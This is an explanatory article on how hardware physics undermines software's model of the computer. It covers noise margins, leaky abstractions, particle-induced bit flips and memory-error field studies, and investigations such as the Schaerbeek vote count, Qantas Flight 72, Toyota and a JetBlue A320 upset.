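# When hardware physics breaks software-level models of computers

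## What does a program assume about the machine that runs it?

Programmers usually treat a computer as an abstract machine rather than a physical object. They assume that memory holds each 0 or 1 until an instruction changes it, and that the processor does exactly what each instruction specifies. Mathematicians who prove programs correct make the same assumptions, as do many theorists of rational agency, who model an agent as a program and leave out the material it runs on. These assumptions hold well enough that most professional programmers never have reason to doubt them.

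In well-documented cases, though, the physics of the hardware has made this model false or incomplete. Energetic particles flip bits in memory. Some processors have defects that make them miscalculate without reporting an error. A program can repeatedly access one part of memory and thereby change nearby data it has no permission to touch, an effect called Rowhammer. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks extract secrets from processors whose final results are all correct. When researchers let an evolutionary algorithm design circuits on real chips, some of the circuits depended on electrical effects that human designers avoid.

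Computer scientists call a description like the programmer's picture an abstraction. It omits lower-level detail, with a guarantee that the omission will not matter for stated purposes. A leak occurs when the omitted detail changes something that the abstraction's user observes or relies on. A working computer has several layers of abstraction, each with its own guarantee.

### How a voltage becomes a bit

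Inside a chip there are only continuous quantities, mostly voltages. If the voltage itself carries the information, small errors accumulate as it passes from circuit to circuit. *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), the notes to an undergraduate hardware course on MIT OpenCourseWare, gives an example in which 0 V stands for black, 1 V for white and the voltages between them for shades of grey. A picture passes through a chain of circuits, some of which copy the voltage $V$ while others turn it into $1 - V$. With an even number of inverting circuits, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out blurred because each circuit adds a small error. Later circuits cannot detect these errors, because $V$ plus a small error is also a valid voltage, which represents a slightly different picture.

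Digital circuits use only two values, and the voltage limits for sending a value are stricter than those for receiving it. A circuit that sends a 0 must output at most $V_{OL}$ volts, while the receiving circuit must accept anything up to a higher limit, $V_{IL}$, as a 0. For a 1, the sender must output at least $V_{OH}$, and the receiver must accept anything down to a lower limit, $V_{IH}$. Engineers call the gaps between the sending and receiving limits noise margins.

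The worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare is an inverter, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Its limits are $V_{OL}$ = 0.5 V, $V_{IL}$ = 1 V, $V_{IH}$ = 3 V and $V_{OH}$ = 3.5 V, so both margins are 0.5 V. If one inverter sends a 0 at 0.5 V and interference on the wire adds 0.4 V, the next inverter receives 0.9 V. That still counts as a 0, so the second inverter outputs a 1 at 3.5 V or more and doesn't pass the interference on. If the interference adds 0.6 V instead, the receiver gets 1.1 V, which falls in the "forbidden zone" between 1 V and 3 V. The rules allow the receiver to treat this voltage as a 0, a 1 or neither, and to respond differently each time.

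Removing noise requires amplification. As the input rises 2 V, from 1 V to 3 V, the output has to fall 3 V, from 3.5 V to 0.5 V, so somewhere in that range a small change in the input causes a larger change in the output. Resistors and capacitors cannot amplify by themselves, which is why logic circuits need transistors.

In return, the designer gets a guarantee, called the static discipline, that a part given valid input voltages will produce valid output voltages after a stated delay. If every part satisfies this guarantee and the wiring contains no loops, the whole circuit satisfies it too, whatever its size. This lets someone who knows no electronics build large systems out of gates.

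The margins on real parts are often thinner, and they depend on what the part has to drive. Nolan, Soltero and Rao (2002), in *Understanding and Interpreting Standard-Logic Data Sheets*, go through the figures for a Texas Instruments chip whose inputs accept anything up to 0.8 V as a 0 and anything from 2 V as a 1. At lighter loads its outputs guarantee at most 0.4 V and at least 2.4 V, a margin of 0.4 V on each side. At the heaviest rated load the guarantee for a 1 falls to 2 V, exactly what the next input needs, and the margin is zero. (An ordinary control input on the same chip draws at most about a millionth of an amp, so driving one comes nowhere near that limit.)

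Mismatched parts can make the margin negative. The NASA Office of Logic Design describes a chip for high-reliability, radiation-hardened systems whose clock input needs 70% of a nominal 5 V supply, or 3.5 V, to register a 1. Many modern devices output 3.3 V at most, so connecting one to this input leaves a margin of −0.2 V, even though each part meets its own data sheet.

Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as charge on a tiny capacitor, which other circuits read and write through a transistor switch. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to read and rewrite every row of cells at short, regular intervals.

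### From gates to a programming language

A few transistors make a logic gate, such as an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. A handful of gates can add one column of a binary sum and pass on the carry, and 64 such units in a row can add two 64-bit numbers. Engineers combine adders, storage and control circuits into a processor, and their arrangement is called its microarchitecture. Modern microarchitectures include caches, which are small, fast memories that keep copies of recently used data, and branch predictors, which guess which branch a program will take so that the processor can start work on it early.

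None of that appears in the next layer up, the instruction set architecture (ISA). The ISA specifies what each machine instruction does to memory and to registers, the processor's own storage slots. For example, it specifies that an "add" instruction puts the sum of two registers into a third. It generally doesn't specify how long the addition takes or what the caches contain afterwards. This is useful because two manufacturers can build very different chips that run the same program.

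The operating system then gives each program what looks like a private range of memory addresses, though the data may be anywhere in physical memory or on disk. The programming language replaces addresses and registers with named variables and functions. Someone who writes `total = price + tax` depends on all these layers but has never read most of their specifications.

### What makes an abstraction correct

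"The hardware does what the program says" is too vague to test. Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, made it precise by borrowing from the way physicists test a theory. Let $p$ be a physical state of the machine, and let $H$ be what physics does to it. Let $R$ be the translation upward, from physical states to abstract ones, and let $C$ be the abstract operation that the machine is supposed to perform. The abstraction is correct if

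$$R(H(p)) = C(R(p))$$

for every state $p$ that it claims to cover. Running the physical system and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating first and running the abstract model.

An adder can compute 1 + 2 as the binary sum 01 + 10. On the physical route, its four input wires carry, say, 0.2 V and 3.8 V for the first number and 3.6 V and 0.4 V for the second. After the adder settles, its two output wires are at 3.7 V and 3.9 V. Both count as 1 under the inverter's thresholds above, so the answer is 11, or 3. On the abstract route, the input voltages are read immediately as the numbers 1 and 2, and arithmetic also gives 3. If something pulls the left output wire down to 0.3 V, the physical route gives 01, or 1, while the abstract route still gives 3.

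Whether the machine is right depends on the choice of $C$ as much as on the circuit. The same two-bit adder, given 11 and 01, outputs 00 because it has no wire for the carry. That output is wrong if $C$ is ordinary arithmetic, where 3 + 1 is 4, but right if $C$ is arithmetic modulo 4, which wraps round to 0 after 3. Programmers know this problem as integer overflow, and it is not a hardware fault.

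Horsman's group allow for measurement error by requiring only that the two answers agree within some tolerance. In a digital machine, noise margins absorb small physical errors, so the bits can be compared exactly. But nobody makes this comparison for every state. There are $2^{128}$ possible pairs of 64-bit numbers, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, so confidence in a real adder rests on a theory of how it works and tests of a tiny fraction of those pairs.

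A proof can close that gap only down to a certain level. CompCert is a C compiler that comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. *How Effective Abstractions Are Opinionated* (Ediger, 2022) points out that the proof moves the room for error into the specifications of what C means and what the assembly code means. Both specifications are mathematical objects, but silicon is physical, and Horsman and colleagues insist that the relation between assembly code and silicon is not itself mathematical. Only experiment and engineering can establish it. *When does a control system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2026) observes that engineers respond to a mismatch between the mathematical model and the physical machine by correcting the machine, whereas scientists who find a mismatch in physics correct the theory.

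$R$ keeps the bits and discards everything else about the physical state, including how long that state took to arise and how much heat it gave off. An abstraction can therefore satisfy the equation and still leak through the properties that $R$ discards.

### The law of leaky abstractions

Joel Spolsky's 2002 essay *The Law of Leaky Abstractions*, published on Joel on Software, made "leaky" the usual word for such failures. Spolsky's law is that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." His main example is TCP, the protocol that carries web pages and email. TCP is meant to deliver data intact and in order, but it runs on top of IP, which may lose, reorder or garble data. TCP therefore checks what arrives and resends anything lost or damaged. But it can't deliver data through a severed cable, and on an overloaded network the data arrive intact but late.

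Programmers who work in assembly language, the level just above the ISA, have the same trouble. They can treat memory as one flat range of addresses, but the operating system may have moved the data at some of those addresses to disk, and fetching it from there takes far longer. Spolsky points out that a program may therefore run at radically different speeds depending on whether it goes through a large table by rows or by columns.

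Gregor Kiczales, a computer scientist at Xerox PARC, had made much the same complaint ten years earlier, in a paper that Embedded Artistry's *Paper: Towards a New Model of Abstraction in Software Engineering* quotes at length. He argued that programmers officially believe an interface hides its implementation, but in practice spend much of their time coping with details it fails to hide. In a later talk, Kiczales (1994) imagined someone building a spreadsheet the obvious way, by creating a hundred small windows in the window system and arranging them in a grid. The code is correct but probably unusable, because most window systems make every window a bulky data structure. He proposed giving each module a second interface, through which its users could adjust such implementation decisions when they needed to.

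He also showed film of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed in the wind in 1940. Its designers had known that the dynamics of bridges could matter but had decided to leave them out. The bridge is a better parallel for hardware than the spreadsheet, because most of the examples from Kiczales and Spolsky concern programs that produce the right answer late, while a leak in the hardware can also produce a wrong answer.

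The word "non-trivial" makes Spolsky's law untestable if a defender can dismiss any abstraction that does not leak as trivial. Defining the word without mentioning leaks avoids this problem. For example, an abstraction could be called non-trivial if it treats at least two physically different states as the same. A single bit qualifies, since 0.2 V and 0.4 V both count as 0. The law can then be tested, but it is still ambiguous. It could mean that somebody with good enough instruments could tell the two states apart, which is close to certain and not very interesting. It could also mean that the difference will affect something the user relies on, which would be interesting but is probably false as a universal claim.

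*All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions*, a Coding Horror blog post, includes the objection that the law is "overly dogmatic" and a counterexample, the arbitrary-precision integer. This software type avoids overflow by storing a large number as a list of machine-sized chunks. It does arithmetic on them much as children do long multiplication, carrying from one chunk to the next. The number $2^{200}$ has the same 61 decimal digits on every computer, whatever multiplication circuit the computer uses.

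A program that multiplies large integers can, it seems, assume that the results will be correct, provided that the machine has enough memory and its multiplier works. A defective multiplier would corrupt the digits, and nothing in the integer type would reveal the error. But the program can't assume how long the multiplication will take. Bernstein, in *Integer multiplication benchmarks*, timed a dozen libraries for multiplying large integers and warned that the choice of compiler and its settings can greatly affect speed. Timing matters in cryptography because encryption software multiplies large secret numbers, and Ediger lists timing, power use and emissions among the ways such software can leak information.

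So the same abstraction can be sound for one user and leak for another. Ediger similarly concludes that some abstractions are watertight "in the ways that matter". He notes that programmers on Earth ignore hardware faults because they are rare, and that where a fault would do more harm, as in server memory, they buy error-correcting memory rather than change the software. This policy is sensible as long as faults stay rare and nobody is trying to cause them. Spolsky's sentence is less useful as a law than as a prompt to ask what an abstraction guarantees, to whom, and under what physical conditions.

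### Three kinds of leak

A fault occurs when hardware violates its specification. The two routes in the equation then give different answers for a state that the specification covers. Examples include bit flips from particle strikes and wrong results from defective processors. Rowhammer is also a fault, because a memory chip should preserve the contents of a row no matter how often a program accesses the rows beside it.

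In a side channel, somebody learns something by measuring a quantity that $R$ discards, such as time. Spectre and Meltdown exploit side channels. The two routes still agree and nothing has malfunctioned, so more reliable components would not help. The slow spreadsheet and the overloaded network also involve time, but no adversary exploits it.

The third possibility is that a search uses behaviour that designers had excluded by convention. The static discipline covers only valid voltages, and only after the circuit has had time to settle. The chip still does something outside those conditions, and a search that scores circuits purely on performance does not rule out circuits that depend on it. The equation does not fail in such cases, because nobody had claimed that it would hold there. The evolved circuits are the main example.

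How a case is classified depends on the specification, which people write. Suppose a memory manufacturer added a line to its data sheet limiting the number of accesses to a row between refreshes. Rowhammer would stop being a fault and become behaviour excluded by convention, even though the hardware was the same. Programmers would then have to obey a rule that they cannot express in ordinary programming languages.

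## How do particles change stored bits?

Noise margins absorb small disturbances, but a single subatomic particle can cause a much larger one. It can drain the charge from a memory cell or push a wire's voltage across the forbidden zone. The hardware is undamaged, but the cell holds the wrong value. Engineers call this a soft error, and also a single-event upset (SEU) when one energetic particle causes it.

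### From a particle track to a flipped bit

A charged particle that passes through silicon knocks electrons loose, and each electron leaves behind a hole that behaves like a positive charge. According to the reference page *Soft Errors from Alpha Particles*, freeing one electron-hole pair takes about 3.6 electronvolts, and an alpha particle (two protons and two neutrons bound together) can leave a chip's packaging with up to 8 million electronvolts. If it loses all that energy in the silicon, it frees about 2.2 million pairs, which amounts to 356 femtocoulombs (fC) of negative charge and an equal amount of positive charge.

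Left alone, the electrons and holes would recombine. *Terrestrial radiation induced soft errors in integrated circuits*, an IEEE lecture by Rauch, shows how the electric fields in transistors pull them apart. The nearest circuit node collects the charge that the field sweeps up, plus some that diffuses in from further away. The track can increase the total because it briefly conducts like a wire and stretches the field deeper into the chip.

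The bit flips if the node collects more than its critical charge, the minimum that changes its state:

$$Q_{\text{collected}} > Q_{\text{crit}}$$

Suppose a DRAM cell has a capacitance of 25 femtofarads and stores a 1 as 1 volt, so that it holds 25 fC. If the read circuit's threshold is half a volt, losing 12.5 fC turns the 1 into a 0. The alpha particle above freed 356 fC, so collecting 3.5% of it is enough to flip the bit. The amplification in each refresh normally removes small errors, but here the next refresh reads the weakened charge as a 0 and writes a clean 0 back, which makes the error permanent.

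Caches and registers use static memory, or SRAM, which holds each bit in two inverters that drive each other. To flip the bit, a particle must disturb one inverter long enough for the other to respond. The inverters then keep each other at the wrong value.

### Alpha particles, neutrons and boron

The alpha particles come from traces of uranium and thorium in the chip's packaging, so neither altitude nor a concrete roof affects how many reach the chip.

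Cosmic rays, mostly protons from space, hit nuclei in the upper atmosphere and produce showers of particles that include high-energy neutrons. A neutron has no charge, so it doesn't free electrons directly, but occasionally one hits a silicon nucleus, and the charged fragments leave a dense track of freed electrons.

Other neutrons lose energy in collisions until they have only about as much as the atoms around them. These thermal neutrons are too slow to break up silicon nuclei, but boron-10, which makes up about a fifth of natural boron, readily captures them. It then splits into an alpha particle and a lithium nucleus, which share about 2.3 million electronvolts. Chipmakers commonly add boron to silicon, and many older chips also had it in their insulating glass. Manufacturers can avoid most of the problem by changing the glass or using boron-11 instead.

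### How Intel and IBM traced the errors

In the late 1970s, users of Intel's 2107, a 4-kilobit DRAM, began to see soft errors, which are random errors that leave no damage. May and Woods (1979), in *Alpha-particle-induced soft errors in dynamic memories*, traced them to alpha particles from uranium and thorium, present in the packaging at a few parts per million. They tested working memory systems, measured how many alpha particles the packaging materials emitted, and used a physical model to predict the error rate of a 4-kilobit test structure. At Bell Laboratories, Yaney, Nelson and Vanskike (1979), in *Alpha-particle tracks in silicon and their effect on dynamic MOS RAM reliability*, described 16-kilobit chips that suffered soft errors from fewer than 0.1 alpha particles per square centimetre per hour. On a chip with an area of 0.2 square centimetres, that is less than one particle every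 two days.

The same year, James Ziegler of IBM proposed that cosmic rays were another significant cause. Researchers expected the effect on the chips of the time to be small, so IBM set out to measure it. *Field testing for cosmic ray soft errors in semiconductor memories* (O'Gorman, Ross, Ziegler and colleagues, 1996) describes four experiments.

The first, called Nitetrain, began in 1983 with a 288-kilobit DRAM that IBM chose for its sensitivity. The team measured its error rate in Essex Junction, Vermont, 0.1 km above sea level, and then under 200 m of rock in Kansas, which stops practically all the neutrons. They took the same tester to Boulder, Colorado (1.6 km), back to Essex Junction, and finally to Leadville, Colorado (3.1 km). Between the two Vermont visits the rate changed by almost a factor of two, because polonium-210 had contaminated the chips and was decaying with a half-life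 of 138 days. They therefore split the soft-error rate (SER) into three parts:

$$\text{SER}(t) = A \cdot 2^{-t/138\ \text{days}} + B + C$$

$A$ is the initial contribution of the polonium, $B$ is the contribution of longer-lived alpha emitters and electronic noise, and $C$ is the contribution of cosmic rays, which is zero underground. The two Vermont measurements and the underground one gave three equations for these three unknowns. Subtracting $A$ and $B$ showed that cosmic rays caused more than ten times as many errors in Leadville as near sea level.

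Engineers state such rates in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one expected failure per billion device-hours, so $n$ devices rated at $\lambda$ FIT and running for $t$ hours should produce $\lambda n t / 10^9$ failures. The Nitetrain chip had about 94,000 FIT in Essex Junction, or one error every 15 months, and 1.1 million FIT in Leadville, or one every 38 days.

An experiment on an ordinary commercial chip gave the cleanest result. Researchers ran 864 4-megabit DRAMs for 4,671 hours on the second floor of a building in East Fishkill, New York, and recorded 24 errors, a rate of 5,950 FIT per chip. They then moved the chips to a nearby vault under 20 m of rock and ran them for longer. They would have seen about 30 errors there at the earlier rate, but they saw none.

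Another experiment showed the effect of critical charge. At full voltage, a set of small, fast memory chips ran underground for nine months without an error, though chips of the same type had errors in Boulder and Leadville. When the team lowered the voltage by more than about 0.4 V, errors appeared underground too. Alpha particles from the chips' own materials had evidently delivered too little charge to flip a bit at full voltage, and lowering the voltage reduced the charge needed.

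Ordinary buildings offer limited protection. Two feet of concrete overhead cut the errors by 40%, and cutting the errors from cosmic rays by a factor of three took more than 0.8 m of concrete plus 19 cm of iron and 18 cm of wood. SRIM's *Trends in Electronic Reliability* adds that purer materials can control errors from alpha particles, at a price, but commercial pressure usually keeps manufacturers from hardening their designs against cosmic rays.

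One particle can also flip several bits. In Leadville, O'Gorman's team saw up to five errors from a single event, always on adjacent lines, and events with more than one error were over twice as common where cosmic rays dominated. Their tester needed two or three minutes to find each error, so they could have counted two strikes as one. *A 55-nm SRAM Chip Scanning Errors Every 125 ns* (2025) describes a test chip that checks itself often enough to tell separate strikes apart. Distinguishing one strike from two matters because most error-correcting codes can repair only a few wrong bits in each group.

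### When a strike on logic disappears

A particle can also hit a gate that stores nothing. The gate's output then jumps to the wrong value and recovers, typically in well under a billionth of a second. This pulse causes an error only if it is at a storage element when the element takes in a new value. There are three ways this can fail to happen.

The logic may block the pulse. If one input of an AND gate is 0, a pulse on the other input does not reach the output. Engineers call this logical masking.

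In electrical masking, a short or shallow pulse shrinks at each gate it passes because the gate needs time to respond. The pulse may vanish after a few gates.

A pulse that reaches a storage element may still not be stored, because storage elements usually sample their inputs once per clock cycle and ignore them in between. This effect is called latching-window masking. At 1 GHz, a clock cycle lasts 1,000 picoseconds, so a 50-picosecond pulse has about a 5% chance of covering the sampling instant. At 4 GHz, the chance is about 20%. Faster clocks therefore reduce this protection, as do designs with fewer gates between storage elements.

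A pulse that gets through becomes an ordinary wrong bit, so it is hard to tell afterwards where the error began. *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), which reports neutron-beam tests on a chip that imitates networks of neurons, gives this as a reason to count only upsets in stored bits.

### Why most recorded memory errors are not strikes

A neutron strike on a chip doesn't make another strike on that chip more likely, so if particles caused most memory errors, the errors would be scattered at random across a data centre. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) covered most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008 and found that errors were far from randomly scattered. These servers had error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits so that the hardware can repair some errors, and they logged the repairs.

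About a third of the machines, and over 8% of the memory modules, had at least one correctable error a year. The average rate was 25,000 to 75,000 FIT per megabit, compared with 200 to 5,000 in earlier studies. But among modules with any errors, the worst 20% produced over 94% of the total. Depending on the type of server, affected modules averaged 20,000 to 140,000 errors a year, while the median was between 42 and 167. A module that had one error was 13 to 228 times more likely to have another in the same month.

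Schroeder's team could not reliably tell soft errors from hard ones, which come from a physical defect and recur, but they inferred from the clustering of errors that most were hard. Busy machines also had two to three times as many errors as idle ones at the same temperature. This is consistent with hard errors, since a bad cell produces a new error each time a program uses it. The pattern also held on two types of server whose hardware regularly scanned the whole memory, which suggests that busy machines were not just detecting more of the errors already there.

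*Cosmic Rays Don't Strike Twice*, a later study of supercomputers and 20,000 Google servers by Hwang, Stefanovici and Schroeder, reached a similar conclusion. It found that a cell can also become error-prone without being permanently stuck, according to StorageMojo's *DRAM errors soft and hard* (2012).

*Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015) objects that the Google figure counts errors rather than the underlying faults, so it doesn't show how often new faults occur. A single bad cell may produce millions of errors, and how many are logged depends on how often the operating system checks for them. The paper compares two supercomputers, Hopper in Oakland, California, near sea level, and Cielo in Los Alamos, New Mexico, at 7,320 feet. Hopper logged about four times as many errors but had a lower fault rate, 25 FIT per memory chip compared with Cielo's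 40.

Both machines regularly rewrote their memory with corrected data, so Sridharan's team could call a fault permanent if its errors came back after a rewrite. On Hopper, about 45% of the DRAM faults were transient, meaning their errors did not come back. This is compatible with Schroeder and colleagues' conclusion that most errors recur, because a transient fault usually produces only a few errors.

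Particle strikes seem to cause most faults in the processors' SRAM. Fault rates in Hopper's larger caches were 1.03 to 1.21 times those predicted by beam tests on the same kind of memory.

### How often would a laptop suffer an upset?

A transient fault need not come from a neutron. Hopper and Cielo used the same three suppliers' memory, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how much neutrons contribute. Sridharan and colleagues put the neutron flux, relative to New York's, at 0.91 for Hopper and 5.53 for Cielo. For supplier B, single-bit transient faults ran at 9.70 FIT per chip on Hopper and 15.61 on Cielo. If the rate is a constant plus a part proportional to the flux $\Phi$, then

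$$\lambda = 8.5 + 1.3\,\Phi$$

and neutrons cause only about 13% of these faults in New York. Supplier A's chips give a similar share. Supplier C's had slightly fewer such faults on Cielo than on Hopper, so no neutron effect shows up at all. The constant part may include alpha particles, which don't depend on altitude, and cells that misbehave only occasionally.

For a cruising airliner, $\Phi$ has to be estimated differently. O'Gorman's team flew memory chips at 9 km and 20 km, but the matching ground test probably picked up many alpha-particle errors, which makes the ratio of flight to ground error rates unreliable. $\Phi$ can instead be estimated from their Nitetrain rates, which rose from Vermont to Leadville by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, for every 136 grams per square centimetre less air overhead. Vermont has 1,033 grams of air per square centimetre overhead and an aircraft at 10 km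 has about 270, so the flux at the aircraft should be about $e^{(1033-270)/136}$, or 270, times higher. This extrapolates well beyond Leadville, but it agrees with the factor of a few hundred that avionics engineers commonly use.

For a laptop with 16 memory chips like supplier B's, running continuously, the formula gives:

| | Sea level | 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| One memory chip | 9.8 FIT | about 350 FIT |
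| One laptop | one upset in about 730 years | one upset in about 20 years |
| One million laptops | about 4 upsets a day | about 140 upsets a day |

On a ten-hour flight, the laptop has roughly a 1 in 18,000 chance of an upset. This estimate depends heavily on what causes the transient faults. If neutrons had caused all of the 9.8 FIT, the interval between upsets in the air would be under three years instead of 20. Many upsets would have no effect, because they would hit unused memory or data that a program overwrites before reading.

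### Smaller transistors, bigger chips

These numbers are far below some that still circulate. Big Think repeats an IBM estimate of one cosmic-ray error a month for every 256 megabytes of DRAM, which would mean about two a day in a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Estimates based on old chips do not carry over to new ones. The 4-megabit DRAM in East Fishkill had 5,950 FIT, or about 1,490 per megabit. Hopper's chips each held a gigabit and had 8 to 19 FIT of single-bit transient faults, or between 0.008 and 0.018 per megabit. In about 20 years the rate had fallen by a factor of several hundred per chip and of roughly 100,000 per bit. (The comparison is loose, since IBM counted every soft error it saw.)

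Soft errors, the bit flips that particles cause, have become less common in DRAM mainly because manufacturers shrank the patch of silicon that collects charge much faster than the charge each cell stores. Other faults have not fallen at the same rate. *Cerberus* (2026), a proposal for protecting memory, cites recent field studies as finding that manufacturing variation and wear increasingly outweigh soft errors as DRAM shrinks. In DDR5, the current generation of main memory, most errors stay within a small region of up to 16 bits per access.

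SRAM and logic could not avoid the problem as easily, because lower voltages and smaller nodes also reduced their critical charge. A particle is less likely to hit a smaller cell, but designers have used the space saved to put more bits on each chip. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, write that sensitivity to single particles has historically decreased, but that the trend does not hold beyond the 5-nanometre generation.

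Google wants to know whether its AI processors, called TPUs, could run in orbit. Its researchers put a recent model, Trillium, in a proton beam while it ran AI programs. Trillium gave a silently wrong result about once per 17 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation dose), mostly because of upsets in its logic and SRAM. Its main memory had an error too large for its ECC to correct about once per 44 rad. A well-shielded satellite in the orbit they are considering would receive about 150 rad a year, so each processor would silently miscalculate about once every six weeks. That is roughly a million FIT, or one error an hour among a thousand processors. At one answer per second, about one answer in three million would be affected, which the researchers consider probably acceptable. They did not determine how such errors would affect a training run, where each step builds on the last.

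The beam results can also be used to roughly estimate the error rate at ground level. New York receives about 13 high-energy neutrons per square centimetre per hour. If these neutrons upset the chip as readily as the beam's protons did, each processor would have a silent error rate of about 100 FIT, and a data centre with 100,000 processors would have one silent error about every four days.

Software also affects what an upset does. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (2026) cites a neutron test by Santini and colleagues in which a small embedded computer hung or needed a reset more often when it ran Linux. The rate of silent errors did not change by a comparable amount.

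On the ground, particles cause only some of the failures in AI hardware. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) studied two and a half years of error logs from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. The memory in its graphics processors (GPUs) went over 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware, in which a control processor was the least reliable part. The logs leave out single-bit memory errors, which ECC corrects automatically, so they omit most of the errors a typical particle strike would cause. In a later version of the study, Nvidia's H100 had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often per GPU as the older A100. Per gigabyte, the H100's error rate was only about a third higher, and the rest of the difference came from its larger memory, 96 gigabytes instead of 40.

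## How can investigators tell whether a particle caused an accident?

A particle strike usually leaves no lasting evidence, because the chip is undamaged and the wrong bit disappears when the program overwrites it or somebody switches the machine off. Investigators therefore tend to diagnose a strike by ruling out other causes, such as a software bug, a failing part, electrical interference or human error. The reliability of the diagnosis depends on whether they considered all the plausible causes and how thoroughly they tested each one. People are also tempted to blame a strike for any failure they can't explain, because the diagnosis is so difficult to disprove.

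### 4,096 extra votes in Schaerbeek

In Belgium's federal election of 18 May 2003, voters in Schaerbeek, a municipality in Brussels, recorded their choices on magnetic cards, which a computer read and counted. The count gave one candidate more personal votes than her party's total allowed. When officials ran the cards through again, she had exactly 4,096 fewer votes.

That number, 4,096, is $2^{12}$. Computers store counts in binary, so changing a single 0 to a 1 adds a power of two. Suppose the candidate had 500 votes, stored as 0000111110100. Changing the first digit gives 1000111110100, which is 4,596. Later votes raise the correct and recorded totals equally, so the gap stays at 4,096 no matter when the flip happened.

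Only four powers of two lie between 1,000 and 10,000. If the error were equally likely to be any whole number in that range, the chance of it being a power of two would be about 1 in 2,250. The size of the error is therefore good evidence that one bit changed.

The 4,096 extra votes are much weaker evidence about what changed the bit. A failing memory cell or an electrical disturbance would add the same number, and so would some software bugs, since programmers often work in blocks of 4,096 bytes. The experts whom Belgium's parliaments had appointed to monitor the election attributed the error to the spontaneous inversion of a bit in the computer's memory. That description doesn't include a cause, and the cosmic ray comes mostly from later retellings. The experts couldn't reproduce the error, which counts against a permanently bad cell or a repeatable bug, but not against an intermittent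 fault. On the Hopper and Cielo supercomputers, neutrons seemed to cause only a small share of transient memory faults near sea level. The share may have been higher for memory made before 2003, but there is no reason to assume it was close to 100%.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) said in its 2011 final report that at least 110 passengers and nine crew were injured.

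The aircraft had three air-data units, which measure speed, altitude and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). One unit began to send bursts of wrong values. The ATSB found that the unit's processor sometimes labelled the value of one measurement as another, so it sent an altitude as an angle of attack of about 50 degrees, when a few degrees is normal in cruise.

When a reading spiked like this, the flight-control computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike was present as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it. They then pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that wasn't happening. According to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025), the Australian report found that this was the only such accident in over 28 million flight hours with that software.

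The ATSB could explain how the bad data moved the aircraft, but not why the unit had started producing it. It considered a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, including signals from a naval radio station near the aircraft's route, and judged each unlikely. The only explanation left on its list was a particle strike. The bureau did not take this as proof, and concluded that there was insufficient evidence to determine whether one was involved.

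The ATSB knew of only three failures of this kind in that model of air-data unit, and two of them, in 2006 and 2008, were in the same unit. Particles striking at random would be unlikely to cause two of the three failures in one unit. The bureau concluded that a rare trigger had probably combined with a marginal weakness in the hardware. A particle could still have been the trigger if the weakness made that unit easier to upset.

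### Toyota and the missing evidence

Toyota recalled millions of cars from 2009 onwards because floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal and some pedals could stick. Some drivers insisted that the electronic throttle had opened by itself. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked NASA engineers to investigate, and both agencies published their findings in February 2011. NASA found no electronic fault that explained the reported cases of sudden acceleration, but warned that this did not prove such a fault was impossible. NHTSA concluded that the two pedal defects were the only known causes, and that many of the other drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal. Most of the data recorders it read from crashed cars had no record of braking.

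An Oklahoma jury heard a different account in *Bookout v. Toyota* in 2013. A 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that one flipped bit could stop a software task that helped control the throttle, and that the car's safety checks might not detect this. Tests on a real car supported him. He also testified that the main processor's memory lacked the error protection that NASA had believed it had. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages.

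Barr's evidence weakens NASA's negative finding, because NASA had partly relied on a protection that, according to Barr, didn't exist. But he did not show that a particle had struck Bookout's car. He described software defects that could corrupt the same memory, and nobody could recover that memory's contents after a crash to see which bits had changed. His tests showed what a flipped bit could do, but not how often bits flip or whether one flipped in this car. The jurors only had to decide whether defective software was more likely than not to blame, which didn't require a view on cosmic rays.

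### The JetBlue upset of 30 October 2025

JetBlue Flight 1230 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its Airbus A320 pitched nose-down. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from the preliminary report that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released in January 2026. NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial index of the board's records, reproduces the report.

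The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. ELAC 2 normally controls the elevators, and ELAC 1 takes over if it fails. JetBlue's service report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, identified ELAC 2 as the cause based on flight-recorder data, and mechanics replaced it. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs. Perhaps ELAC 2 issued a wrong command, the aircraft's monitoring detected it, and people were hurt before the switchover was complete. Investigators have not confirmed that sequence.

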